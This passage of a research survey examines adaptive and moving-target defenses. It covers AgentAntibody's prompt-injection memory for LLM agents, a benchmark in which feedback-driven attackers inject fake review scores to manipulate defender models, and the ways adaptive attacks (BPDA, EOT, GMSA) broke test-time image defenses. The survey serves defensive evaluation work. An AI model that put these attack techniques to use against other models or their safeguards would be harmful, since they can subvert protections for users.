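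Using different models for the learning judge and the grader reduces the overlap in their errors. Hu and Hooi run the learning judge on the same model as the rest of their defense and use GPT-4o-mini as the grader. However, both use the same rubric, which rates harm from 1 to 10 and counts a 7 or above as a successful attack, so both could score a harmful response below 7 for the same reason, such as missing detail.

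Choi and colleagues checked how much errors of this kind affected Membrane's results. Its learning judge came from a different model family than the guard. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the true labels changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points per attack on the chatbot benchmark. Rescoring the stored responses with an unrelated grader changed the results for guarded models by no more than 0.3 points. Shared errors therefore probably had little effect on those scores.

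### AgentAntibody

*AGENTANTIBODY* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the most detailed published records of a defense learning during a test. The system protects agents against prompt injection, including requests that fit the user's instructions but violate a limit the user never stated. For example, a user asks an agent to handle requests for a quarterly financial report, and someone outside the company emails asking for a copy. Sending the report would complete the task, but this user wants to approve any release of internal material.

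AgentAntibody's memory is a library of records called antibodies. Each record describes the action a piece of text is meant to make the agent take, how the text presents the request, and how the action relates to the user's goal. It also contains conditions for a match, exceptions, a threshold, and a response, such as asking the user to confirm a particular action. The system removes names, addresses and document titles from the parts it uses for matching, so a record can apply to new cases.

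When new text arrives, a model rates how well it fits each of the three descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then calculates

confidence = (s_intent + s_mechanism + s_goal) / 3 × G

Here G is the share of the required conditions that hold, or zero if any exception applies. In the financial report example, the ratings are 1, 0.75 and 1, and all the conditions hold. The confidence is 0.92, above the record's threshold of 0.75, so the agent asks the user before sending anything.

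The library can start empty. If an attack succeeds without matching any record and the user reports it, the system writes a new record. It uses later reports of successful attacks or false alarms to adjust existing records. In the experiments, the benchmark's scoring program stood in for the user and could send up to ten reports of each kind per agent.

Weng and colleagues used test-before-update scoring. For each attack, they froze the library, ran the agent and recorded the outcome before allowing the library to change. They never rescored an earlier case. This keeps the defense from getting credit for an attack it has already learned from, but the next attack can still belong to the same family.

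The tests covered nine simulated agents from three benchmarks, with 80 attacks on each agent. The library started empty, and the cumulative attack success rate, averaged over the three benchmarks, fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80. By then the library held 2.44 records on average, and the defense had reused an existing record in 89.9% of encounters.

The attack success rate fell from 35.0% over the first five attacks to 6.1% over all 80, but only part of this fall comes from averaging the early successes over more attacks. The rates work out to 1.75 successes in the first five attacks and about 4.9 in all 80. That leaves about 3.1 successes in the last 75, or roughly 4%, so the defense did become much harder to beat on this stream. The researchers limited each stream to 80 attacks so that a longer test wouldn't favor their system over defenses that don't learn.

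They also reported the success rate over the last 50 attacks, which leaves out the defense's early failures. Progress was uneven, and on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long, open-ended tasks, the last 50 attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time against agents built on GPT-4o-mini and 12.0% of the time against those built on Gemini 3.1 Flash.

The 80-attack limit matters most on LatentBoundaryBench, which the researchers built to test unstated limits like the one on the financial report. With three of the four underlying models, an average of two attacks per stream succeeded, or 2.5%, and none of the last 50 did. If the next 320 attacks also failed, the reported rate would fall to 0.5% even if the defense did not improve further.

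The number of attack families each agent faced on this benchmark was also two. The finance agent, for instance, faced only payments to new recipients and unusually large payments to known ones. The results match what would happen if each family got through only once, as in the invented example, but averages alone can't confirm this.

The feedback was also unusually good. The same program scored each attack and told the defense about it. If the program was accurate, using it for both purposes would not have hidden many attacks. In ten of the twelve combinations of benchmark and model, fewer than six attacks per stream succeeded on average, so the limit of ten reports would seldom have mattered. But real users may never notice that their agent sent a document to the wrong person, and the defense would then have nothing to learn from.

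No experiment in the paper or its supplement includes an attacker who reacts to the memory. The researchers drew the attacks in advance, shuffled them once, and presented them to every defense in the same order. The 6.1% therefore does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed by changing methods after being blocked. Le and colleagues, by contrast, ran feedback-driven attacks against their Self-Evolving Defense, and *Beyond Handcrafted Security* reports results for two adaptive settings alongside four static attacks.

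AgentAntibody's results show that its lessons transfer within a benchmark's attack distribution. When Weng and colleagues replaced the structured descriptions with a memory of exact attack text, attack success against the GPT-4o-mini agents rose from 2.5% to 100% on LatentBoundaryBench and from 11.7% to 27.5% on AgentDyn. The full system therefore recognized what later attacks had in common with earlier ones, even when their wording differed.

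Another experiment suggests that these common features were fairly predictable. Three volunteers who had not seen the attacks together wrote nine starting records for each agent, using only general security knowledge. With these records, the cumulative success rate after 80 attacks was 2.0%. This version also kept learning during the attacks, so the volunteers' records alone don't explain the low rate.

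### An attacker that uses feedback

*Adaptive Adversaries*, the ICML 2026 benchmark that Jain and colleagues used for their replay experiment, isolates what an attacker gains from earlier rounds. The attacker sees the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program. The defender keeps no memory, so any change between rounds comes from the attacker or from chance variation in the defender's replies.

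The three models each played attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, for 945 battles of up to 15 rounds. In one scenario, the defender had to reject a conference paper whose review scores were too low, while the attacker controlled the author's reply to the reviewers. In one battle, the attacker won in round 12 by adding a section of supposedly corrected scores to the reply, and Gemini, the defender, accepted the paper.

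A battle counts as a success if the attacker wins in any round up to the cutoff:

| Defender | After round 1 | After round 5 | After round 10 | After round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

(An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.) The overall rate was still rising when the battles ended, so these attackers had not found everything they could in 15 rounds. These figures are not directly comparable with AgentAntibody's 6.1%, which is measured per attack instead of per battle.

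More rounds give an attacker more chances as well as more feedback. To separate the two, Jain and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios in which every attacker had up to 15 attempts. Attackers who could see the earlier rounds won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none. A static attack suite gives the attacker none of this feedback from the defense under test, however many prompts it contains.

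In another experiment, the defender remembered the earlier rounds of a battle. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker won 17 of 54 battles, down from 31. Telling the attacker that the conversation would persist didn't help it, as it then won only 8. Memory can therefore help a defender even when the attacker is using feedback, and the benchmark's standard setup leaves out this advantage. This defender remembered only the conversation so far, however, so the experiment doesn't show how an attacker would fare against rules learned from many users.

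## How did image classifiers that adapt at test time fare against attacks built for them?

Memory can help a defender because the attacker can't simply repeat what worked before. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, made this the main argument for classifiers that keep changing after release. On this view, any fixed model, even one with some randomness, is a "sitting duck" because an attacker who finds one mistake can use it forever.

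### The hope for a moving target

Goodfellow illustrates the problem with a very simple attack. The attacker submits ordinary test images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image again and again. If the classifier's error rate is r, finding the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. Over m tries, the attacker therefore gets a wrong answer on a share of about

(m − 1/r) / m

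Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker with 10,000 tries needs about 50 to find a mislabeled image and can succeed on nearly all the rest by resubmitting it, for an error rate of about 99.5%. To hold this attacker to 5%, the classifier could mislabel only about one in 10,000 ordinary images. Adversarial training doesn't help, because it generally doesn't reduce mistakes on ordinary images. Randomness helps only a little, because if the classifier gets some image wrong more often than right, the attacker can keep submitting that image and succeed more than half the time.

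A defense that changes can do better than a fixed one. Goodfellow's example stores every input and gives no answer when the same input returns, so an attacker can exploit each mistake only once. It isn't practical, since two people may innocently submit the same email to a spam filter, and an attacker can add a little noise to each copy. It also fails against an attacker who has a copy of the model and can collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance, then use each one once.

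Goodfellow hoped for a defense whose updates are hard to predict. An attacker might know everything about the model at one moment, but that knowledge would go out of date as the model changed, which Goodfellow calls "white fading to black box". Goodfellow's agenda contains no experiments, and he doubted that changing the model would be enough without other measures, such as limiting the number of queries and refusing uncertain inputs.

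### Cleaning the image or adjusting the model

Much of the work that followed was on adaptive test-time defenses, which either purify the input or adjust the model.

Most of these purifiers adjust the pixels in a series of small gradient steps, as the attacker does, but they need an objective that doesn't require the correct label. SOAP makes two slightly different views of the image and adjusts the pixels until the classifier gives similar outputs for both. AID-purifier uses a second network to estimate how likely it is that someone has tampered with the image, then changes the pixels to lower that estimate. Hedge Defense moves the image away from all classes at once, on the theory that this changes a wrong prediction more easily than a correct one.

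Among the defenses that adjust the model, closed-loop control adds a correction to the signals at each layer to pull them back toward the patterns that clean images produce. SODEF passes the signals through a layer that solves a differential equation designed to settle at a stable point, so that small disturbances die out.

### Nine defenses tested again

Croce and colleagues tested nine of these defenses, all from 2020 to 2022, with attacks chosen for each one. The attacker could change each pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8/255 of its full range, and knew everything about the defense except its random numbers. In the table, the static model is the same classifier without adaptation, and prediction times are relative to that model's.

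| Defense | What it changes | Cost | Reported robust accuracy | Re-measured | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Model | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Closed-loop control | Model | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Hedge Defense | Image | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Anti-Adversary | Image | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| SOAP | Image | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| ATLD+ | Image | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
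| AID-purifier | Image | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Natural supervision | Image | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| ADP | Image | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The table's figures for closed-loop control are for much smaller alterations, of at most 2/255. Croce and colleagues also had to rebuild that defense from incomplete instructions, and their version scored 34.5% on the developers' own kind of test instead of 50%. They ran natural supervision on batches of 50 images instead of 512 to fit it on one graphics processor, which may have weakened the defense.

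All nine reported figures were too high, four of them by more than half. Five of the defenses started from a static classifier that was already robust. None improved it, and four made it weaker. Some of these losses could be due to chance, which can move a score by a couple of points in tests on about 1,000 images. The evidence that the defenses didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did harm, except for AID-purifier, which lowered the score by 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on a similar dataset with 100 classes.

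The other four started with little or no robustness, and three of them ended with robust accuracy of 12.6% or less. The fourth, ADP, adds noise to an image and then removes it with a trained network. It raised robust accuracy from zero to 33.7%, which is still well below the 49% to 67% that the five robust static models achieved.

### A transfer test that mostly sent clean images

Several developers had tested their defenses by transfer, making attack images against the static model and then giving them to the full defense. Tests of SODEF and natural supervision used AutoAttack, the standard attack suite for fixed classifiers, and its default settings caused a serious error.

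AutoAttack returns the original image if its attacks fail or if the classifier already mislabels the image. This doesn't affect the score when the static model is the target. But in a transfer test, where the adaptive defense is run on images made to attack the static model, the defense receives an unaltered image wherever the attacks failed. They failed against SODEF's static model on 53.9% of images, so SODEF received at least that share unaltered.

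Discarding failed attacks can raise a defense's score, because a failed attack may leave an image so close to being misclassified that the defense's own processing causes the mistake. AutoAttack can also raise the score because once it finds a mistake, it doesn't try to make the classifier confident in it. Some of its successful images may therefore be only barely misclassified, and almost any further processing can correct them.

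SODEF scored 60.9% on AutoAttack's images, seven points above its static model. Croce and colleagues then used a version of PGD that pushed every image as far toward a mistake as it could, and tested SODEF on all the resulting images, whether or not they had fooled the static model. SODEF's score fell to 52.2%.

A warning sign in the published results for natural supervision was that the defense scored 67.79% against AutoAttack but only 63.83% against a single, simpler attack. AutoAttack combines several attacks, so it should have lowered the score more. An attack on the full defense, using BPDA to get past the purification and EOT to average over its randomness, lowered the score to 58.4%.

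### An attack through the purifier

SOAP's developers had reported 51.02% accuracy against an attack that takes one gradient step on the static model. In their tests, this attack often lowered accuracy more than PGD with many steps, which should be the stronger attack. This suggests that something was wrong with their PGD attack.

SOAP cleans an image by taking five steps toward agreement between the image's two views. It repeats this with eleven different limits on how much the image may change and keeps the version with the best agreement. The simplest form of BPDA uses only the gradient at the final cleaned image, which is a poor approximation when the cleaning takes several steps. Croce and colleagues also calculated gradients at the intermediate images and averaged them, so that each attack step pushed the image toward a mistake at every stage of the cleaning. After 1,000 attack steps,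 robust accuracy was 3.7%.

Anti-Adversary adjusts each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it has already chosen. This almost never changes the label, so it rarely corrects a mistake, but it flattens the loss that most attacks follow, which makes mistakes harder to find. Croce and colleagues used an attack that uses only the final label, and accuracy under attack was 66.6% both with and without the defense. Images made against the static model lowered both figures to 63.7%.

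The developers of closed-loop control argued that an adaptive attack was infeasible, partly because nobody could calculate the gradient of the whole correction process. Croce and colleagues approximated it by letting the defense compute its corrections, then taking the gradient of the final pass only. This cut robust accuracy from 34.5% to 9.5%, and a better search cut it to 5.6%.

Such errors are harder to catch when a defense needs a lot of computation, because each step of an attack has to repeat the defense's work. Running a thousand attack steps against SOAP on a single image takes at least as much computation as half a million ordinary predictions. Croce and colleagues suggest that this could become an advantage if a defense forced attackers to use even more computation than the defender. But when testing takes this much computation, a defense may score well only because the attack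 stopped too early.

### Purifiers built on image generators

Later purifiers use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures by removing it a little at a time. The defense adds noise to the attacker's image to mask the small alteration, and the diffusion model then removes the noise over dozens of steps. The best-known example is DiffPure. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack with an estimated gradient.

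Computing an exact gradient would have required storing the results of every step, which took more memory than the available hardware had. *ADBM* (2024) recounts how researchers found the original gradient estimate to be flawed and proposed two replacements, but argues that tests with both were still too weak. In its own evaluation, DiffPure's accuracy under attack rose from 42.16% to 49.02% when the defense added more noise, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

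This correction of more than 20 points is large, although DiffPure kept much more of its robustness than SOAP did. DiffPure's score could still fall. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, calculate exact gradients by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the others when needed, which saves memory but takes longer. They found weaknesses in purifiers of this type that tests with approximate gradients had missed. They also found that randomness in the purification can substantially change the measured score, and that evaluators often fail to control for it.

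Few developers have the resources to run many such tests. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that one successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 processors. The purifier also sometimes made the classifier mislabel images it would otherwise have labeled correctly, so it is hard to tell how many errors the attack caused.

### Test-time defenses for CLIP

Much of the recent work aims to protect CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. CLIP turns images and phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into lists of numbers called embeddings, then chooses the phrase whose embedding is closest to the image's. Adversarial training of such a large model takes a lot of compute and tends to reduce its accuracy on clean images, so a defense that leaves the weights unchanged is attractive.

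Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced the test-time counterattack, or TTC. They had noticed that attacked images were unusually stable. When they added a little random noise n to an image x, the embedding f(x) moved less for attacked images than for clean ones. They measured this movement as

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If τ is 0.2 or more, TTC treats the image as clean and only adds the noise. If τ is lower, TTC takes a few gradient steps that move the embedding as far as possible from where it started. The attacker has pushed the image toward a wrong label, so moving it away often restores the right one.

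Averaged over 16 datasets, TTC raised CLIP's robust accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17% for alterations of up to 1/255, while accuracy on clean images fell from 61.51% to 59.75%. For alterations of up to 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.09% to 20.63%. But Xing and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew CLIP's weights and didn't know about the counterattack. These were transfer tests, like those that had overstated the earlier purifiers' robustness. The researchers acknowledge that adaptive attacks can get around defenses of this type.

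*ATAC* (2025), which proposes a rival defense to TTC, tested both defenses with attacks built for them. One of the attacks on TTC looks for images whose embeddings hardly move when TTC tries to push them away. With alterations of up to 4/255, both defenses lost most of their robustness. ATAC kept significantly more than TTC and took longer to attack. *Self-Calibrated Consistency can Fight Back for Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that TTC's repairs were unreliable even under strong attacks that weren't built for it. The repaired embedding sometimes moved toward another wrong label, and the result could depend on whether the image was flipped.

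The stability that TTC relies on also depends on the amount of noise. Malik, Naseer and Khan found in *Beyond False Stability* (2026) that attacked images are more stable than clean ones under weak noise but much less stable under strong noise. They therefore use strong noise to decide when to switch on an existing defense. With TTC, this raised the average of clean and robust accuracy from 65.7% to 71.4% on eight datasets.

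Malik and colleagues made their attack images against CLIP without its defense, so their results don't show how the defense would fare against an attacker who knows about the noise test. Such an attacker could search for alterations that fool CLIP and also stay steady under strong noise. The difference between clean and attacked images largely disappeared in adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so it isn't a general property of attacked images.

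New designs continue to appear. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes R-TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts for each image to make its predictions more confident, and TAPT, which adjusts both text and visual prompts. *AGC* (2026) points out that R-TPT, TTC and a third method, TTP, must all calculate gradients for each prediction, which slows them down. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) lists several more prompt-tuning methods and proposes its own defense. High scores against attacks built for undefended CLIP are weak evidence for any of these defenses, since TTC scored well against such attacks too.

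### When the attack also trains the model

Some defenses learn from a whole batch of inputs before labeling any of them. Researchers call this transductive learning. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe the contest between such a defense and an attacker as a game. One round goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives a batch of ordinary images with their correct labels. The attacker also knows the training data, the starting model and the defense's learning procedure.
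2. The attacker alters each image within the agreed limits and sends the altered batch U′ to the defender, without the labels.
3. The defender runs the learning procedure on U′, which produces a new model F*.
4. A referee counts how many images in U′ the new model labels correctly.

The defender moves last, so the attacker has to fool a model that doesn't exist yet and that the attack itself will help to create. In symbols, the attacker's problem is

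choose U′ to maximize L_a(F*, U′), where F* minimizes L_d(F, U′)

Here L_a measures the new model's mistakes on the altered images, and L_d is the quantity the defense minimizes when it learns. This is a two-level optimization, because the attacker must solve the defender's problem before evaluating each batch. The learning procedure has no gradient the attacker can easily use. Chen and colleagues argue that BPDA doesn't help either, since retraining a model is much more complicated than the cleaning operations BPDA was designed for.

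An obvious attack is to make a batch that fools the current model, run the defense's learning procedure on it, attack the resulting model, and repeat. Chen and colleagues call this the Fixed Point Attack and found it weak, because a batch that fools one model may not fool the next, which has learned from that batch.

Suppose stripes fool the starting model. After learning from a striped batch, the model ignores stripes but mislabels images with dots. Learning from a dotted batch then makes it ignore dots and become vulnerable to stripes again. Each batch fools the model only as it was before learning from that batch.

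The Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) keeps all the earlier models and looks for a batch that fools all of them. In the example, it would search for a pattern that works on both the model that ignores stripes and the one that ignores dots. A batch that fools several likely models has a good chance of fooling the next. If the attacker has models F_0 to F_i so far, one version of GMSA maximizes the average loss

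(1/(i + 1)) × [L_a(F_0, U′) + … + L_a(F_i, U′)]

and the other maximizes the smallest of these losses, which concentrates the search on whichever model is hardest to fool. After each search, the attacker runs the learning procedure on the new batch and adds the resulting model to the collection. At the end, the attacker submits the batch that did the most damage to the model trained on it.

### Results for batch learners

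Chen and colleagues tried these attacks on several defenses. Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) keeps a collection of clean and attacked training images. When a new image arrives, RMC finds the 1,024 most similar examples, trains the model further on them, and then classifies the image. Defensive entropy minimization (DENT) adjusts a small set of scaling parameters in the network for six steps to make its predictions on the current batch more confident.

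The researchers also tried two defenses of their own. One trains a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) from scratch on labeled training images and the unlabeled attacked batch, encouraging the network to represent both groups the same way. The other repeats adversarial training from scratch with new random numbers each time a batch arrives.

The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. For GMSA, each row gives the result for the stronger version of the attack. The transferred images come from running AutoAttack on a static model.

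| Defense | Static model alone | Transferred images | Fixed Point Attack | GMSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary starting model | 0.0% | 94.2% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained starting model | 44.3% | 77.9% | 40.8% | 39.6% |
| DENT, most robust starting model | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| DANN | 0.0% | 66.6% | 54.0% | 5.5% |
| Retraining with new random numbers | 45.3% | 72.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% |

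When RMC started from an ordinary model, it appeared to stop almost every attack built against the static model, but it stopped very few once the attacker ran RMC's learning procedure while searching for adversarial images. When it started from an adversarially trained model, its accuracy under attack was slightly lower than that model's alone. The drop was much larger on handwritten digits, from 87.7% to 58.8%.

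DENT's developers had reported that it gained more than 20 points when they ran AutoAttack directly on the adapting model. Chen and colleagues repeated this test with seven starting models and found gains of 21 to 27 points. When each model faced the strongest attack against it, DENT did between 0.6 points worse and 2.4 points better than the static model. Even these small gains are uncertain because the researchers used AutoAttack on the static models and other attacks on DENT.

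Ordinary PGD was enough to defeat DENT. It did about as well as GMSA when the researchers ran it 14 times on each image and kept the result that made the static model most confident in a wrong label. This probably worked because DENT makes the model more confident in the answers it already favors, so adaptation may change a barely wrong answer but is likely to leave a confidently wrong one in place. The best evidence for GMSA comes from DANN, whose accuracy was 54.0% when the attacker targeted only the latest model and 5.5% when the attacker targeted all the models.

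URejectron, another defense in the study, trains a second network to tell the new batch apart from the training data and refuses to label inputs that look different. Its designers had proved limits on both its errors and its rejections of normal inputs for simple enough families of classifiers. Chen and colleagues tested it on photographs of traffic signs with a deep network, which the proof doesn't cover. It worked against images made with PGD, but a different attack altered images so slightly that many got past it and were mislabeled. It also rejected all the harmless photographs that the researchers had brightened slightly, although the classifier labeled 98.9% of them correctly.

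Only the retraining defense gave a clearly positive result. The attacker trained ten models with different random numbers and looked for images that fooled all of them, but many of those images failed against the defender's newly trained model. Robust accuracy rose from 45.3% to 54.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 94.3% on handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since attacks often transfer between models.

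The gain seems to come from secrecy, because the attacker can't see the random choices that shape the new model. Nothing in the description of the experiment suggests that the new model learns from the attacked images. A better attack could still lower the score. The defense also takes a lot of compute, because it makes 110 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set for each new batch.

### Games with many rounds

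A deployed defense processes many batches, and Chen and colleagues point out that this requires evaluators to make several choices that earlier work left unclear.

The result of an evaluation depends partly on whether the defender's randomness is private. If the defender draws random numbers after the attacker has sent a batch, the attacker can run the same learning procedure but will get a somewhat different model. An evaluator who gives the attacker the random seed is testing a weaker defense.

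Evaluators also have to decide whether the attacker can see the defense's updated state after each round. Without that access, the attacker has to guess the current model from the starting model and the batches sent so far. In one of their tests, RMC's developers had let the attacker target the model left over from the previous round, but the attack ignored the update that RMC would make before answering. Chen and colleagues hid both the state and the random numbers, which favors the defender, and their attacks still succeeded.

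The order of the inputs also matters. In practice, an attacker may be able to collect many images and choose which ones to send together, rather than passing on each batch as it arrives. To test this, Chen and colleagues attacked up to 256 images at a time, sorted them by their correct labels, and sent them to DENT in batches of 128. DENT then did worse than the static model in all seven cases, by 2.5 to 7.7 points.

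DENT's learning rule probably explains this. The rule makes each prediction more confident and also encourages an even spread of predictions over the classes in each batch. An even spread is reasonable for a random mixture of photographs, but in a batch of mostly airplanes and cars, the rule pushes some predictions toward the wrong classes. The attacker gained this advantage without altering the images any further, and a test with the images in their natural order would not have revealed it.

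### What these defenses remember

DENT, the purifiers and TTC all return to their starting state after each input or batch, so they are still exposed to the simple attack in Goodfellow's agenda. If a defense has no randomness and always starts from the same state, an image or batch that fools it once will fool it every time. The results for these defenses are evidence about adaptation to the current input, but they provide little evidence about whether a defense can become stronger by learning from past attacks.

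RMC is the main exception because it starts each round with the model from the previous round. Chen and colleagues ran it on sequences of 1,000 images, long enough for changes to build up. However, they report only the robust accuracy over the whole sequence, which doesn't show whether RMC became harder or easier to fool as it adapted.

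## Does randomizing or rotating a defense make it stronger, or only harder to test?

A defense that changes at random or on a schedule can make a successful attack harder to reuse, even if the defense doesn't learn. This approach, called moving-target defense, comes from computer security, where researchers had worked out some of its limits by 2011.

### Moving targets in computer security

Many attacks on ordinary software work only if the attacker knows where a program keeps certain code in memory. Address space randomization loads the code at a random location, so an attack written for the usual location will typically crash the program instead of taking it over. A version for Linux appeared in 2000, and most major operating systems now include one. Other kinds of software diversity use a secret key to scramble a program's instructions or stored data. A moving-target defense also replaces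 the secret while the program is running.

Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) asked in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* what these repeated changes add to a single random choice. They assumed the attacker already knows of a flaw in the program and only needs to get around the secret.

Changing the secret doesn't stop attacks that work without knowledge of it. An attacker who slips commands into a website's database queries doesn't need to know where the code sits in memory. Other attacks trick the program into applying the secret key to the attacker's own data, so they work whatever the key is.

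Rotating a randomized defense helps a little against guessing. One version of address space randomization had 65,536 possible locations for the code, and attackers broke into a server protected by it in 216 seconds on average. If the location stays the same, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess and needs about 32,768 guesses on average, compared with 65,536 if it changes after every guess. Changing the location therefore at most doubles the attacker's average time, here to about seven minutes.

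An attacker may also send a request that makes the program leak its secret. Changing the secret then helps only if the change comes after the leak and before the attack. Software can build the attack automatically, so that gap may be as short as two network round trips.

Evans and colleagues found that rotating a secret helps most against attacks that uncover it piece by piece. Suppose an attacker can work out a four-byte key one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most 1,024 probes and about 500 on average. If the key changes every 100 probes, the attacker has to find all four bytes before the next change. In their model, the attacker succeeds in about 0.09% of these 100-probe windows, which raises the average to roughly 110,000 probes. If the key changes every four probes, the average is about 17 billion. They still count the 100-probe schedule as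 ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90%.

Gradient attacks on classifiers and trial-and-error searches for prompts also proceed piece by piece. But a new key has nothing in common with the old one, whereas two classifiers trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. How much progress an attacker loses when the model changes therefore depends on how different the new model is. In *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, Anderson and Mitchell even found settings in their mathematical models where changing the defense made the protected system less secure.

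### Pools of models

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. The system keeps several networks and picks one at random to classify each image. It sets the probabilities by modeling a game in which the attacker knows them but doesn't know which network will be picked next. In a test with three networks on handwritten digits, an attack built for one network fooled that network on 88% to 98% of images. The randomized system misclassified about 70% under the most effective of these attacks. With six networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the randomized system's accuracy under attack was 42%, compared with about 20% for most of the networks alone.

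Each of these attacks targeted a single network. The attack built for one of the three digit networks still fooled each of the other two on about 64% of images, so an attack aimed at all three might have done better. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) makes the same objection to choosing among three to six known models, since the protection depends only on the attacker not knowing which model is in use, and one image may fool them all.

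A pool can also be weaker than its best member. When Sengupta and colleagues picked among adversarially trained networks with equal probability, the pool misclassified about 23% of images under the strongest attack. The most robust network alone never misclassified more than 20%. However, they ran the strongest attack on only 20 images.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that attacking a pool of classifiers by averaging their gradients, as EOT does with random draws, can fail even when a working attack exists. Suppose a pool has two classifiers, and think of the image as a point on a map. Moving the point north by the full allowed distance fools one classifier, and moving it that far east fools the other. The averaged gradient points northeast, and moving that far northeast may fool neither, even though moving straight north would fool the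 pool half the time.

The paper's attack takes the pool's classifiers one at a time, adds a perturbation against each, and keeps it unless it raises the pool's expected accuracy. Earlier researchers had reported that choosing at random between two models improved robust accuracy by about 15% over a single adversarially trained model. Under the new attack, the pool did worse than the single model.

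*Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) uses a pool of ten models and replaces the whole pool after 1,000 queries. Each model is a copy of a base model with random noise added to its weights, retrained on differently transformed images. Some copies are also adversarially trained. The most confident model answers each query. The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with nine of the ten models adversarially trained.

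| Attack | What the attacker used against Morphence | Fixed, adversarially trained model | Morphence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step (FGSM) | Full access to the base model | 36.6% | 38.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | Full access to the base model | 1.3% | 40.9% |
| Repeated queries (SPSA) | Answers from the live pool | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Copied model, then FGSM | Answers from the live pool | 39.3% | 40.8% |
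| Copied model, then Carlini and Wagner's attack | Answers from the live pool | 54.7% | 55.0% |

Morphence had a large advantage only against images that Carlini and Wagner's attack had fitted closely to the base model, which did not answer queries. When the attacker learned from the live pool, the advantage was less than four points. On handwritten digits, Morphence did much better against SPSA (97.8% versus 59.4%), but its advantage against the two copied-model attacks was under two points. None of the five attacks had full access to the pool.

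Rashid and Such (2023) tested four moving-target defenses, including MTDeep and Morphence, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. The attacker tried to get a malicious program labeled harmless. In one attack, the attacker trained four substitute models of different types on the detector's answers, altered the malware to fool them, and submitted it only if it fooled at least three. This attack succeeded up to 96% of the time on two sets of Android programs and up to 42% on Windows programs. In another, the attacker copied features from harmless programs into the malware until the detector let it through, which took fewer than 150 queries against most of the defenses.

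Two of the four defenses hardly changed the models they used. MTDeep's optimizer had settled on a single network, and DeepMTD creates new models only when the system is idle. StratDef, which switches among models of different types, did better. On one of the Android datasets, fewer than 1% of the programs built with substitute models evaded it, although the attack that copied features was much more effective.

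### Three effects in one score

Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of images against a frozen copy of a defense, but on only 20% when the defense changes at random. The changes may have made the gradient noisier, so the attack missed image alterations that would have fooled the defense. In that case, more computation would close the gap. Or the changes may have made what the attacker had already learned useless, which is a real obstacle for anyone attacking the live system.

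The score also depends on how many times the attacker may submit the finished image, because a random defense may stop it nine times and let it through on the tenth. Repeated tries therefore make the defense weaker. The defense does become stronger when the attacker loses progress, but a weaker attack signal makes it look stronger than it is.

### Luck across repeated tries

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call the effect of repeated tries the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If a randomized classifier labels an attacked image correctly with probability p on each independent try, the probability that it does so on all N tries is

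p^N

With p = 0.99, this is 99% for one try, about 90% for ten, 37% for 100, and 0.004% for 1,000.

Lucas and colleagues compared randomized defenses with versions that reuse the same random numbers for every prediction. A fixed version always gives the same answer to the same image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. If 100 images each have a 0.99 probability of being labeled correctly, both versions label about 99 correctly on the first try, so a test that submits each image once can't reveal the difference between them. After 100 tries, the randomized version has mislabeled about 63 of the images at least once, while the fixed version has still mislabeled only about one.

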